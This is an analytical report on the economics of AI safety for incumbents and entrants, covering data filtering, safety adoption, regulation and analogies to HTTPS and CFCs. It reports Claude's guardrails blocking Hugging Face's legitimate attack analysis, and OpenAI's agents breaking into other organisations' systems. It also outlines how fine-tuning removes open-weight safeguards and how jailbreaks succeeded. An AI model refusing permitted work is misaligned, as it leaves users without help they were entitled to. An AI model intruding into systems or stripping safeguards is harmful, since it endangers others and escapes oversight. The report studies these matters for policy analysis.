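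Safety training is slightly harder to remove than a classifier because it is in the weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. The attacker can make the model write the examples. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

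The developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid some of these problems by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from a model's pretraining data.

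O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in two stages, much like Anthropic's classifiers. A simple program first checks each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small language model then classifies the rest as documents to keep or remove. The researchers trained that model on about 198,000 documents, including some that experts had labelled.

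The small language model used an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per processor-hour, filtering the 550 billion tokens cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000. Filtering 15 trillion tokens, a more realistic amount for a large model, would cost about 27 times as much, or $160,000 to $240,000, which is about 0.1 percent of what Z.ai spent on research computing in half a year.

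The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If a model ten times larger were trained on the same text, filtering's share of compute would fall from 0.83 percent to about 0.08 percent. The share is smaller for large developers, but even for the small developer it is under 1 percent.

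To test the filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning these models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

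Harmless fine-tuning was a problem for the other methods too. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while filtering kept working. Customers of open-weight developers often fine-tune models on their own data, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

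But 10,000 steps is not much of a barrier in itself. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost perhaps $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. The data sets and tests they borrowed for their experiments cost more than $200,000 to create, although they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend on text that is actually dangerous.

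Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant passage, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences prevented attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

Later studies support the main result, with caveats. *Deep Ignorance* covered models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so it matters how the result changes with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover what the filter removed. An unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after training, weakened even faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times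 as much text to undo the strongest filter as to undo the unlearning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with a penalty during pretraining when the model predicts the unwanted text well. In a test with medical text and a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that removing viral proteins from the training data weakened performance on viruses, especially in larger models, but not on other proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) is less encouraging and stresses the limits of leaving data out of such models.

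Casper and colleagues cite a study in which the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss proved ineffective. They suspect that implementation details, which developers rarely publish, matter a great deal. A developer may also not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to train again from scratch, which an incumbent can survive more easily than an entrant.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work for technical knowledge but not for attitudes such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost any data. Filtering is harder still for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Only a firm that pretrains its own model can filter, because one that builds on somebody else's open model inherits whatever that model learned.

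### What entrants have adopted

Casper and colleagues studied the ten open-weight developers with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They took each developer's most popular model family of 2025 and checked the developer's documentation for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
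| Testing what happens after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

The six that mentioned training data came from Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, all rich companies. The documentation for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five. OpenAI was the only developer to report tampering tests, for which it fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original.

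The survey counts what developers report, and Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. Some of the six were referring to data used late in training, which probably gives less protection. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025 and the survey covers models from that year, so few of the developers could have used its method. A survey of models trained in 2026 would be a fairer test.

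Z.ai did change its behaviour the following year. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, though some of them work for Z.ai. They also call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but that is general advice to developers, not evidence that Z.ai filters its own data.

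Government tests measure how a model behaves, which documentation can't show. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI, but the difference is too large for the choice of questions alone to explain. Training a model to refuse such requests is among the oldest published safety techniques.

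The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies, not including Moonshot, in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

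The index measures policies, research and openness about them more than the safety of any model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, relying mostly on public material and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. These include all three companies that received an F, so their low grades may be partly due to not answering. A small developer that does good work but has nobody to write it up would also score badly.

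### Free techniques that go unused

A firm's failure to use a free technique doesn't by itself show that cheaper research would change little, because the firm may lack something else it needs to use the technique. An entrant that ignores gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, may be unable to afford the computing or may have nobody who can write the policies. Research that makes the tool faster, or provides more published policies, could lead that entrant to adopt it.

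The test is more convincing when the costs that remain after a technique is published are small. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which risks it will measure and what it will do about them. Publishing one takes staff time but almost no computing, and other developers can copy the leading companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their frameworks, and gave Z.ai, xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek grades from D+ to F. Meta and Alibaba could easily afford a better framework. But carrying out the promises in a framework costs more than publishing it, and a company may prefer not to make promises that its rivals haven't made.

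Filtering is a less certain case. Running the filter would take only about 0.1 percent of Z.ai's research computing, so that cost can hardly decide whether the company filters. The need for experts to label the data, the risk of having to train again, and the loss of harmless biology along with the dangerous material might be bigger obstacles. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed more than 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A more accurate filter would remove less harmless material, so research could still help, but cutting the computing cost further would not.

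Some firms may have no reason to adopt safeguards. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is absent or unsettled, developers often adopt them because they fear for their reputations. That fear gives little protection against harms that customers never see. If neither its customers nor its government asks about the risk of biological weapons, a developer gains nothing from a filter, even one that costs nothing to run.

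## The safety standard each firm has to meet

How much a firm spends on safety also depends on how safe regulators, customers and journalists expect it to be, and they expect more of some firms than of others. A failure at OpenAI makes headlines in many countries, while the same failure at a start-up may go unnoticed. The firm facing the highest expectations therefore has the most to save when a safety technique gets cheaper. But expectations can also rise once everyone knows the technique is cheap, and that can eliminate the saving.

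### A stricter limit for the incumbent

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model a market in which an incumbent has to be safer than an entrant. Each firm chooses whether to label each of its training examples with the most useful answer or the safest one, which may be very different for a question about a dangerous chemical. The firm then fits a regression to all its examples, so its model's answers are a compromise between useful and safe.

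The compromise has two kinds of loss. The performance loss is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the most useful ones, and the safety loss is the average squared distance between its answers and the safest ones. Each firm minimizes its performance loss while keeping its safety loss below a limit, τ. A firm that exceeds its limit damages its reputation.

Jagadeesan and colleagues give the incumbent a lower limit τ than the entrant for two reasons. Some laws and proposals put heavier duties on developers that train with more computing power, and the public is more likely to notice violations in a product with many users. Customers choose whichever model performs best, so the entry threshold is the number of training examples the entrant needs to perform at least as well as the incumbent while staying within its own limit.

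### An incumbent with unlimited data

Suppose first that the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. If the incumbent labels a share α of its examples for usefulness, its answers are the weighted average of the useful and the safe ones. Let L be the average squared distance between the most useful and the safest answers, a measure of how much the two goals conflict. The incumbent's performance loss is then (1 − α)²L and its safety loss is α²L. It raises α until the safety loss reaches τ, which happens at α = √(τ/L), and its performance loss is

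(√L − √τ)²

More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety limit. The entrant's only loss comes from having too little data, and it shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is the rate at which data improves the model. The entrant catches up when the two losses are equal, so the entry threshold is proportional to

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

An entrant can therefore overtake an incumbent that has infinitely more data, as long as safety costs the incumbent some performance.

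When L = 1 and τ = 0.36, the incumbent labels 60 percent of its examples for usefulness, and its performance loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If research finds safety techniques that interfere less with usefulness, and L falls to 0.49, the incumbent can label 86 percent for usefulness, and its loss drops to (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

The entrant saves nothing because it had no safety limit to meet, and it now faces a much better rival. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier measurements on language models. At that rate, matching a loss 16 times smaller takes about 3,500 times as much data (16^(1/0.34)).

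### Limited data, and limits on both firms

The 3,500-fold increase exaggerates what would happen in practice, because no incumbent has unlimited data. Jagadeesan and colleagues also calculate the entry threshold for an incumbent with N examples. If N is small, a shortage of data hurts the incumbent more than its safety limit does, and the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. In a middle range the threshold grows more slowly, roughly as N^0.75, and beyond that range it stops growing.

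The theorem gives only proportions, but setting its unknown constants to 1 shows the pattern. If the incumbent has 2,000 units of data, the entrant needs about 220 when L is 1 and about 2,000 when L is 0.49. Cheaper safety eliminates the entrant's ninefold data advantage, which is a large loss but much smaller than 3,500-fold.

Most real entrants also have some safety limit. Suppose the incumbent again has unlimited data, its limit is 0.64 and the entrant's is 0.81. With L = 1, the lowest performance losses the incumbent and entrant could achieve are 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, so the looser limit gives the entrant an advantage of 0.03. If L falls to 0.9025, the losses are 0.0225 and 0.0025, and the advantage shrinks to 0.02. By the theorem for this case, the entrant then needs a little more than twice as much data as before to overtake the incumbent.

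If both firms have the same safety limit, the entrant loses the advantage of a looser one, and no finite amount of data lets it overtake an incumbent with unlimited data. So in this model, a uniform safety standard is the best possible rule for the incumbent.

### How well the model fits AI firms

Some evidence supports the assumption that entrants work to a looser limit. In the US government's tests, a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. Lawmakers have also proposed lighter duties for smaller firms. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would set audit requirements based on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

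Customers sometimes switch to a less restricted model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM, Z.ai's open model. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, uses the episode to argue against the guardrails. The switch to GLM is also a small example of the entry that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe.

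Some entrants choose a stricter standard than the law requires. The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promise to allow some independent testing and to follow common technical standards. Mistral and Cohere sell to businesses and governments, which may hold a little-known supplier to a stricter standard than a famous one. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises, so signing may have placed little burden on the firms.

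The assumption that customers choose on performance alone is weaker. Many choose open models because they are cheap, but the economic model leaves out price. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that different customers care about different kinds of question, so an entrant could win some of them by specialising.

The model also leaves out the fixed cost of safety, F. It includes only the performance lost to safety measures, such as the capability that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 loses to its cyber safeguards. Research that reduces this loss helps the incumbent most, because the incumbent was losing the most. Research that makes classifiers or testing cheaper to develop lowers F, which is a bigger burden for the entrant. Both kinds of research are called cheaper safety, but they can have opposite effects on the gap.

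Safety and performance don't always conflict. Training with human feedback made OpenAI's models more useful, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that their result might not hold when a single model can meet the safety goal without losing performance.

The model covers entry but leaves open whether the entrant survives. A successful entrant will attract the attention the incumbent had. Anthropic, for example, was an entrant only a few years ago and is now among the most closely watched companies in the industry. If the entrant then has to meet the incumbent's safety limit with far less data, it falls behind again.

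Jagadeesan and colleagues see a dilemma for regulators. Stricter scrutiny of the dominant firms can open the market to new firms, but those firms enter by being less safe.

### Standards that rise with the technology

So far τ has stayed the same while safety got cheaper, but a regulator might lower it. In the example with unlimited data, suppose the regulator responds to the fall in L by cutting the incumbent's τ from 0.36 to 0.16. The incumbent's loss is then (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 instead of 0.01, and the entrant needs about five times as much data as it did at the start, instead of 3,500 times. A stricter standard that binds only the incumbent thus protects the entrant, while one that binds both firms can hurt it.

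Under American negligence law, safety standards might rise without anyone rewriting them. A common test, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a classifier would prevent an expected $5 million of harm a year at the entrant with a $50 million inference bill. The classifier costs $11.85 million under the old method, so the entrant could reasonably go without it. If the entrant can copy the new method for $2.5 million in total, going without the classifier becomes negligent.

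If the entrant can't copy it and would have to pay $20.5 million, a court that considers the precaution's cost to that particular firm would excuse the entrant, but a court that asks what careful firms in the industry do might not.

Senators discussed a test of this kind in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the proposal would allow the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and President Trump had suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

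Australia announced plans in November to write the rising standard into law. Every company offering frontier AI there would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and respond to updated rules as the technology changes, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet announced the threshold for "frontier", so it is unclear how many entrants the rules would cover.

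A cheaper safety technique can leave firms paying more if the required standard rises in response. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator values each unit of safety at $10 million a year and raises the required level, s, until one more unit would cost the leading firm more than that. With the old technique, any firm pays $5 million × s². The extra cost of raising s is $10 million × s, so the regulator sets s at 1 and each firm pays $5 million. A new technique then halves the incumbent's cost to $2.5 million × s², while the entrant copies it imperfectly and pays $4 million × s². The regulator now raises s to 2, so the incumbent pays $10 million and the entrant pays $16 million.

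| | Required level | Incumbent pays | Entrant pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 1 | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| New technique, same standard | 1 | $2.5m | $4m | $1.5m |
| New technique, higher standard | 2 | $10m | $16m | $6m |

Under the higher standard, both firms spend more than before the discovery, and the entrant spends more than three times as much. Even if the entrant copied the technique perfectly, it would spend $10 million, twice what it spent originally. This result depends on the regulator valuing every extra unit of safety equally. If each extra unit were worth less than the last, the regulator would raise the standard less and total costs could fall.

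### Why an incumbent might want a stricter rule

According to WLRN, Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September 2026 by asking when business leaders had ever asked for rules that would bankrupt them. One possible answer from economists is that the leaders expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A rule that raises every firm's costs can still increase one firm's profit if it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

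If a new rule costs each of the two firms $2 million a year, the incumbent, which answers 10 billion queries a year, pays 0.02 cents per query, and the entrant, which answers 100 million, pays 2 cents. If the entrant raises its price to cover the cost, or leaves the market, the incumbent can raise its own price. An increase of 0.1 cents per query would bring the incumbent another $10 million a year, five times what the rule costs it.

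Later economists added innovation. Robert Innes and Joseph Bial (2002) studied competing firms investing in cleaner technology, and showed that a firm that succeeds can gain from a stricter pollution standard because its rivals find it harder to meet. In Steven Puller's 2006 model, the regulator bases the standard on the technology that firms have developed. A firm might then hold back from innovating to avoid a tougher standard, or innovate to bring about one that raises its rivals' costs.

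By Puller's reasoning, a developer with a cheap classifier might publicise it so that regulators require one from everybody. If that were its only aim, it would keep the method secret. Anthropic published most of its method but not its attack records, so its behaviour only partly fits the theory.

The theory also needs rules that cost rivals more than they cost incumbents. The cost of proving that a safeguard works falls harder on small firms, but capability loss falls harder on incumbents. A rule like the Frontier Act, with audits scaled to revenue, would also remove much of the incumbents' advantage in spreading fixed costs.

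Incumbents also gain little from a rule that their cheapest rivals can ignore. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may never deal with an American regulator, and customers can run the model on rented computers. If American firms had to raise their prices to pay for safety, some customers would switch to such models. The theory would be much more plausible if the rules also kept foreign open models out of the market, or if large customers refused to use models without a safety certificate.

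The argument also requires prices to rise. Even if entrants disappear, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may still cut prices to win customers from one another. The argument is stronger if these firms also agree to slow down, which is why the dispute over regulation has become a dispute about antitrust law.

What a standard measures also matters. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI supplier that has to meet a visible requirement, such as documentation, before customers will buy. The supplier meets the requirement exactly, and reduces actual harm only as far as the risk of penalties makes worthwhile. In the paper's example, preventing all harm takes 0.6 units of effort. The supplier makes an effort of 0.23 when customers find it hard to switch and there are no independent audits, and the full 0.6 when switching is easier and independent audits are strong.

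Burnat and Davidson do not model firms of different sizes. But if their argument holds, a standard that mostly requires paperwork is not worth its cost to anyone except an incumbent that wants fewer rivals. The paperwork is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms more than large ones, and it may do little to reduce harm.

### The standards body and the White House accord

The critics' strongest evidence is that the leading firms want to write the standards themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before Amodei's essay that month calling for a slower pace.

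Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, an article in The Information based on unnamed sources, reports that they hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They are modeling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are unknown.

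The companies had first wanted a federal role, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. Meta's opposition suggests that rules don't simply protect big companies. Meta is rich, but it trails the three leaders in the most capable models and has released the weights of many of its own, so a standard that suits them may not suit it.

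According to 李, the group does not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first evaluations, though they could come under the standards once their models are capable enough. The authority would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in the rules.

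Leaving small developers out of the first evaluations saves them money and gives them the looser limit that helps an entrant in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues. But leaving them out of the rule-making could hurt them. The leaders could write tests that suit their own systems, for example by assuming that a developer controls the only copy of its model, which isn't true for open-weight developers. And if large customers begin to ask for the authority's certificate, a voluntary standard becomes a condition of doing business, even for firms that had no part in writing it.

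The White House also took a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", according to NDTV Profit. The accord has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All six companies can easily afford an auditor and a committee, and no small developer signed.

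### The price of outside evaluators

Amodei has promised to admit permanent evaluators to Anthropic, and he wants government to help place evaluators like them inside every leading developer. In an essay quoted by The American Conservative, he calls for "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies". The magazine argues that such rules would strangle new companies, because only rich and established ones could meet them.

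It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. But according to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a price for it.

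Spread over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a third of Z.ai's annual spending, based on its accounts for the first half of 2025. But an entrant would only have to host a few evaluators, not build an evaluation industry. If ten evaluators cost $3 million a year, that would be about 0.004 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.5 percent of Z.ai's spending. Z.ai's share would be over a hundred times larger, but still affordable. The same team would take 15 percent of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

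The investment could also lower the price for entrants. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to work with other developers. If Anthropic pays to train evaluators and make the first attempts at a method, later customers get a more experienced service. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, and a pooled fund could charge small developers less.

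Critics also doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that pay them. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes a lack of trust caused by close ties between the industry and some evaluators, who also share funders. This affects the gap as well as safety. If Anthropic chooses its evaluator and the evaluator's methods become the norm, entrants will have to meet a test shaped around Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

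### The antitrust waiver

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver to let developers coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether this would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the companies' request a ruse, though they too want a way to structure safety talks.

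The waiver's effect on entrants depends on what it lets firms agree about and who can join. If firms can share attack records and test results, and entrants can join, the waiver could give entrants the one part of Anthropic's classifiers that they can't get from a paper. If only the leaders can join, they learn from the attacks on one another and entrants fall further behind in safety.

The effect of an agreement to slow development is harder to judge. The American Conservative argues that it would let the leaders cut their spending without fear of being overtaken by hungrier rivals. That works only if the rivals slow down too. The best open models were only about four months behind in May 2026, so if the leaders alone paused for six months, the followers could catch up. The leaders would keep their position if the agreement froze every firm, or if it slowed the leaders while export controls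 kept computing chips from their Chinese rivals.

The American Conservative argues that Amodei wants something close to this, since he supports both coordination with China and limits on what it can buy. But both policies also make sense to someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, so his support for them doesn't reveal his motive.

### Real danger and commercial interest

Economists call alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The American Conservative applies the phrase to AI. In AI, though, the same company can want a rule on moral grounds and also profit from it.

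Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He still warns, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious because they came as Chinese open models were undercutting American prices. She believes the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

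Their concerns have some basis. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and OpenAI pulled a planned release that it judged unsafe. That would be an expensive gesture if it were only for show, and OpenAI's rivals would be happy to see it slow down. But Mills reports that investors expect the leading firms to justify enormous valuations with ever better models and to keep customers from moving to open ones. A firm under that pressure has good reason to prefer rules that hold its competitors back.

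Some critics would leave safety to each company, which would avoid a common standard that favours the leaders. Huang told an audience in September that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But the public would then have to rely on each firm's own judgement, and a firm that never looks for a danger can easily feel confident. Von Thun prefers public rules, and points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

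Since motives are hard to observe, the design of a rule is a better guide to whom it will help. Several measures would make safety rules harder to use against rivals: duties that grow with a firm's size, pooled funding for evaluators, seats for entrants on the standards body, and sharing of attack records under a confidentiality agreement. The reported plans for the authority cover testing, incident reports and auditors, but neither Stan nor 李 mentions any plan to give smaller developers the leaders' attack records.

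## Cheaper compliance in other industries

AI safety rules are too new for anyone to know which firms they will help, but other industries have already had to meet costly standards. Let's Encrypt gives away the certificates that websites need for encryption, so anyone could use a cheaper technique as the required standard rose. The standard also rose when the world replaced ozone-destroying chemicals, but large companies owned most of the new technology. American cement plants and European websites had to meet new rules without any cheap shared technique.

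### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts web pages as they travel between a website and a browser. Without it, an attacker on the network can read or change them. To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust, called a certificate authority, confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site. Installing it often took more than an hour, and site owners had to repeat the work every year or so.

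Almost all of this cost was fixed, because encrypting traffic takes very little computing on a modern server. With a $178 certificate, a site with 10,000 page views a year paid 1.78 cents per view, and a site with 100 million paid less than a thousandth of a cent.

Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The server places that value at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the requester controls the site. It then issues the certificate, with no manual work at either end. The certificates last only 90 days, which encourages site owners to automate renewal too.

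The nonprofit that runs the service, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), spent about $3 million in 2018 and expected to spend $3.3 million in 2019. Aas and colleagues report that its certificates covered 155 million domain names in January 2019, so each name cost about two cents a year. Corporate sponsors provided 83 percent of ISRG's funding in 2018.

Let's Encrypt was itself an entrant. Browsers and phones can take years to start trusting a new certificate authority, and buying one that they already trusted would have cost $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser immediately. ISRG (2025) says it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust.

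### Small sites, large sites and browser warnings

Small sites adopted Let's Encrypt much more than large ones. In early 2019 it served 35 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular, but only 5 percent of those in the top thousand. None of the top hundred used it until that summer. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was already reaching the cheaper end of the web-hosting market in its first year.

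Many small site owners never had to decide whether to get a certificate, because about 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half of all domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers. A free certificate was less useful to people who had to set it up themselves. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, a 2016 Carnegie Mellon University study, found that only 54 percent of domains were using the certificates they had obtained.

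Meanwhile, browser makers were raising the standard. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not Secure" if they asked for a password or a credit card number. Chrome extended the label in October 2017 to any unencrypted page where the user typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages (Chromium, *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*). Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

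Free certificates and browser warnings arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Data from Aas and colleagues on 141,000 sites that stayed popular throughout the period help a little:

| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open to the public |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
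| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of unencrypted sites fell by about 800 a month up to February 2017, when the warnings had only just begun. It fell by about 1,700 a month over the next 11 months, then by about 800 a month again. The warnings probably explain part of the faster fall, but hosting companies were also adding automatic certificates during those years.

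The largest sites could easily afford certificates, so free ones can't explain why they switched to HTTPS. By the time Chrome's warning covered every unencrypted page, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. Without free certificates, the warnings would have left small sites to choose between paying perhaps $178 a year and displaying a label that frightens visitors.

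Overall HTTPS use rose greatly, although sources measure it differently. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that 30 to 45 percent of Chrome page loads used HTTPS in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent did by about 2020. ISRG, using Firefox data, describes a global rise from below 30 percent to around 80 percent. ISRG's director gives a starting figure of 39 percent in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025).

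Chrome's latest rule covers public sites but not private addresses, such as office intranets, where certificates are still hard to get. Thompson and colleagues justify the exception mainly by the lower risk of attack there and the number of warnings it avoids. Even so, the stricter standard applies more or less only to sites that can comply cheaply.

The leading sellers of paid certificates charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015, even though Let's Encrypt gave certificates away. This may be because many large sites wanted certificates that also verify the company's identity, which Let's Encrypt does not offer. So the security gap between small and large sites narrowed without the established sellers having to cut their prices.

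### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and many aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed less likely.

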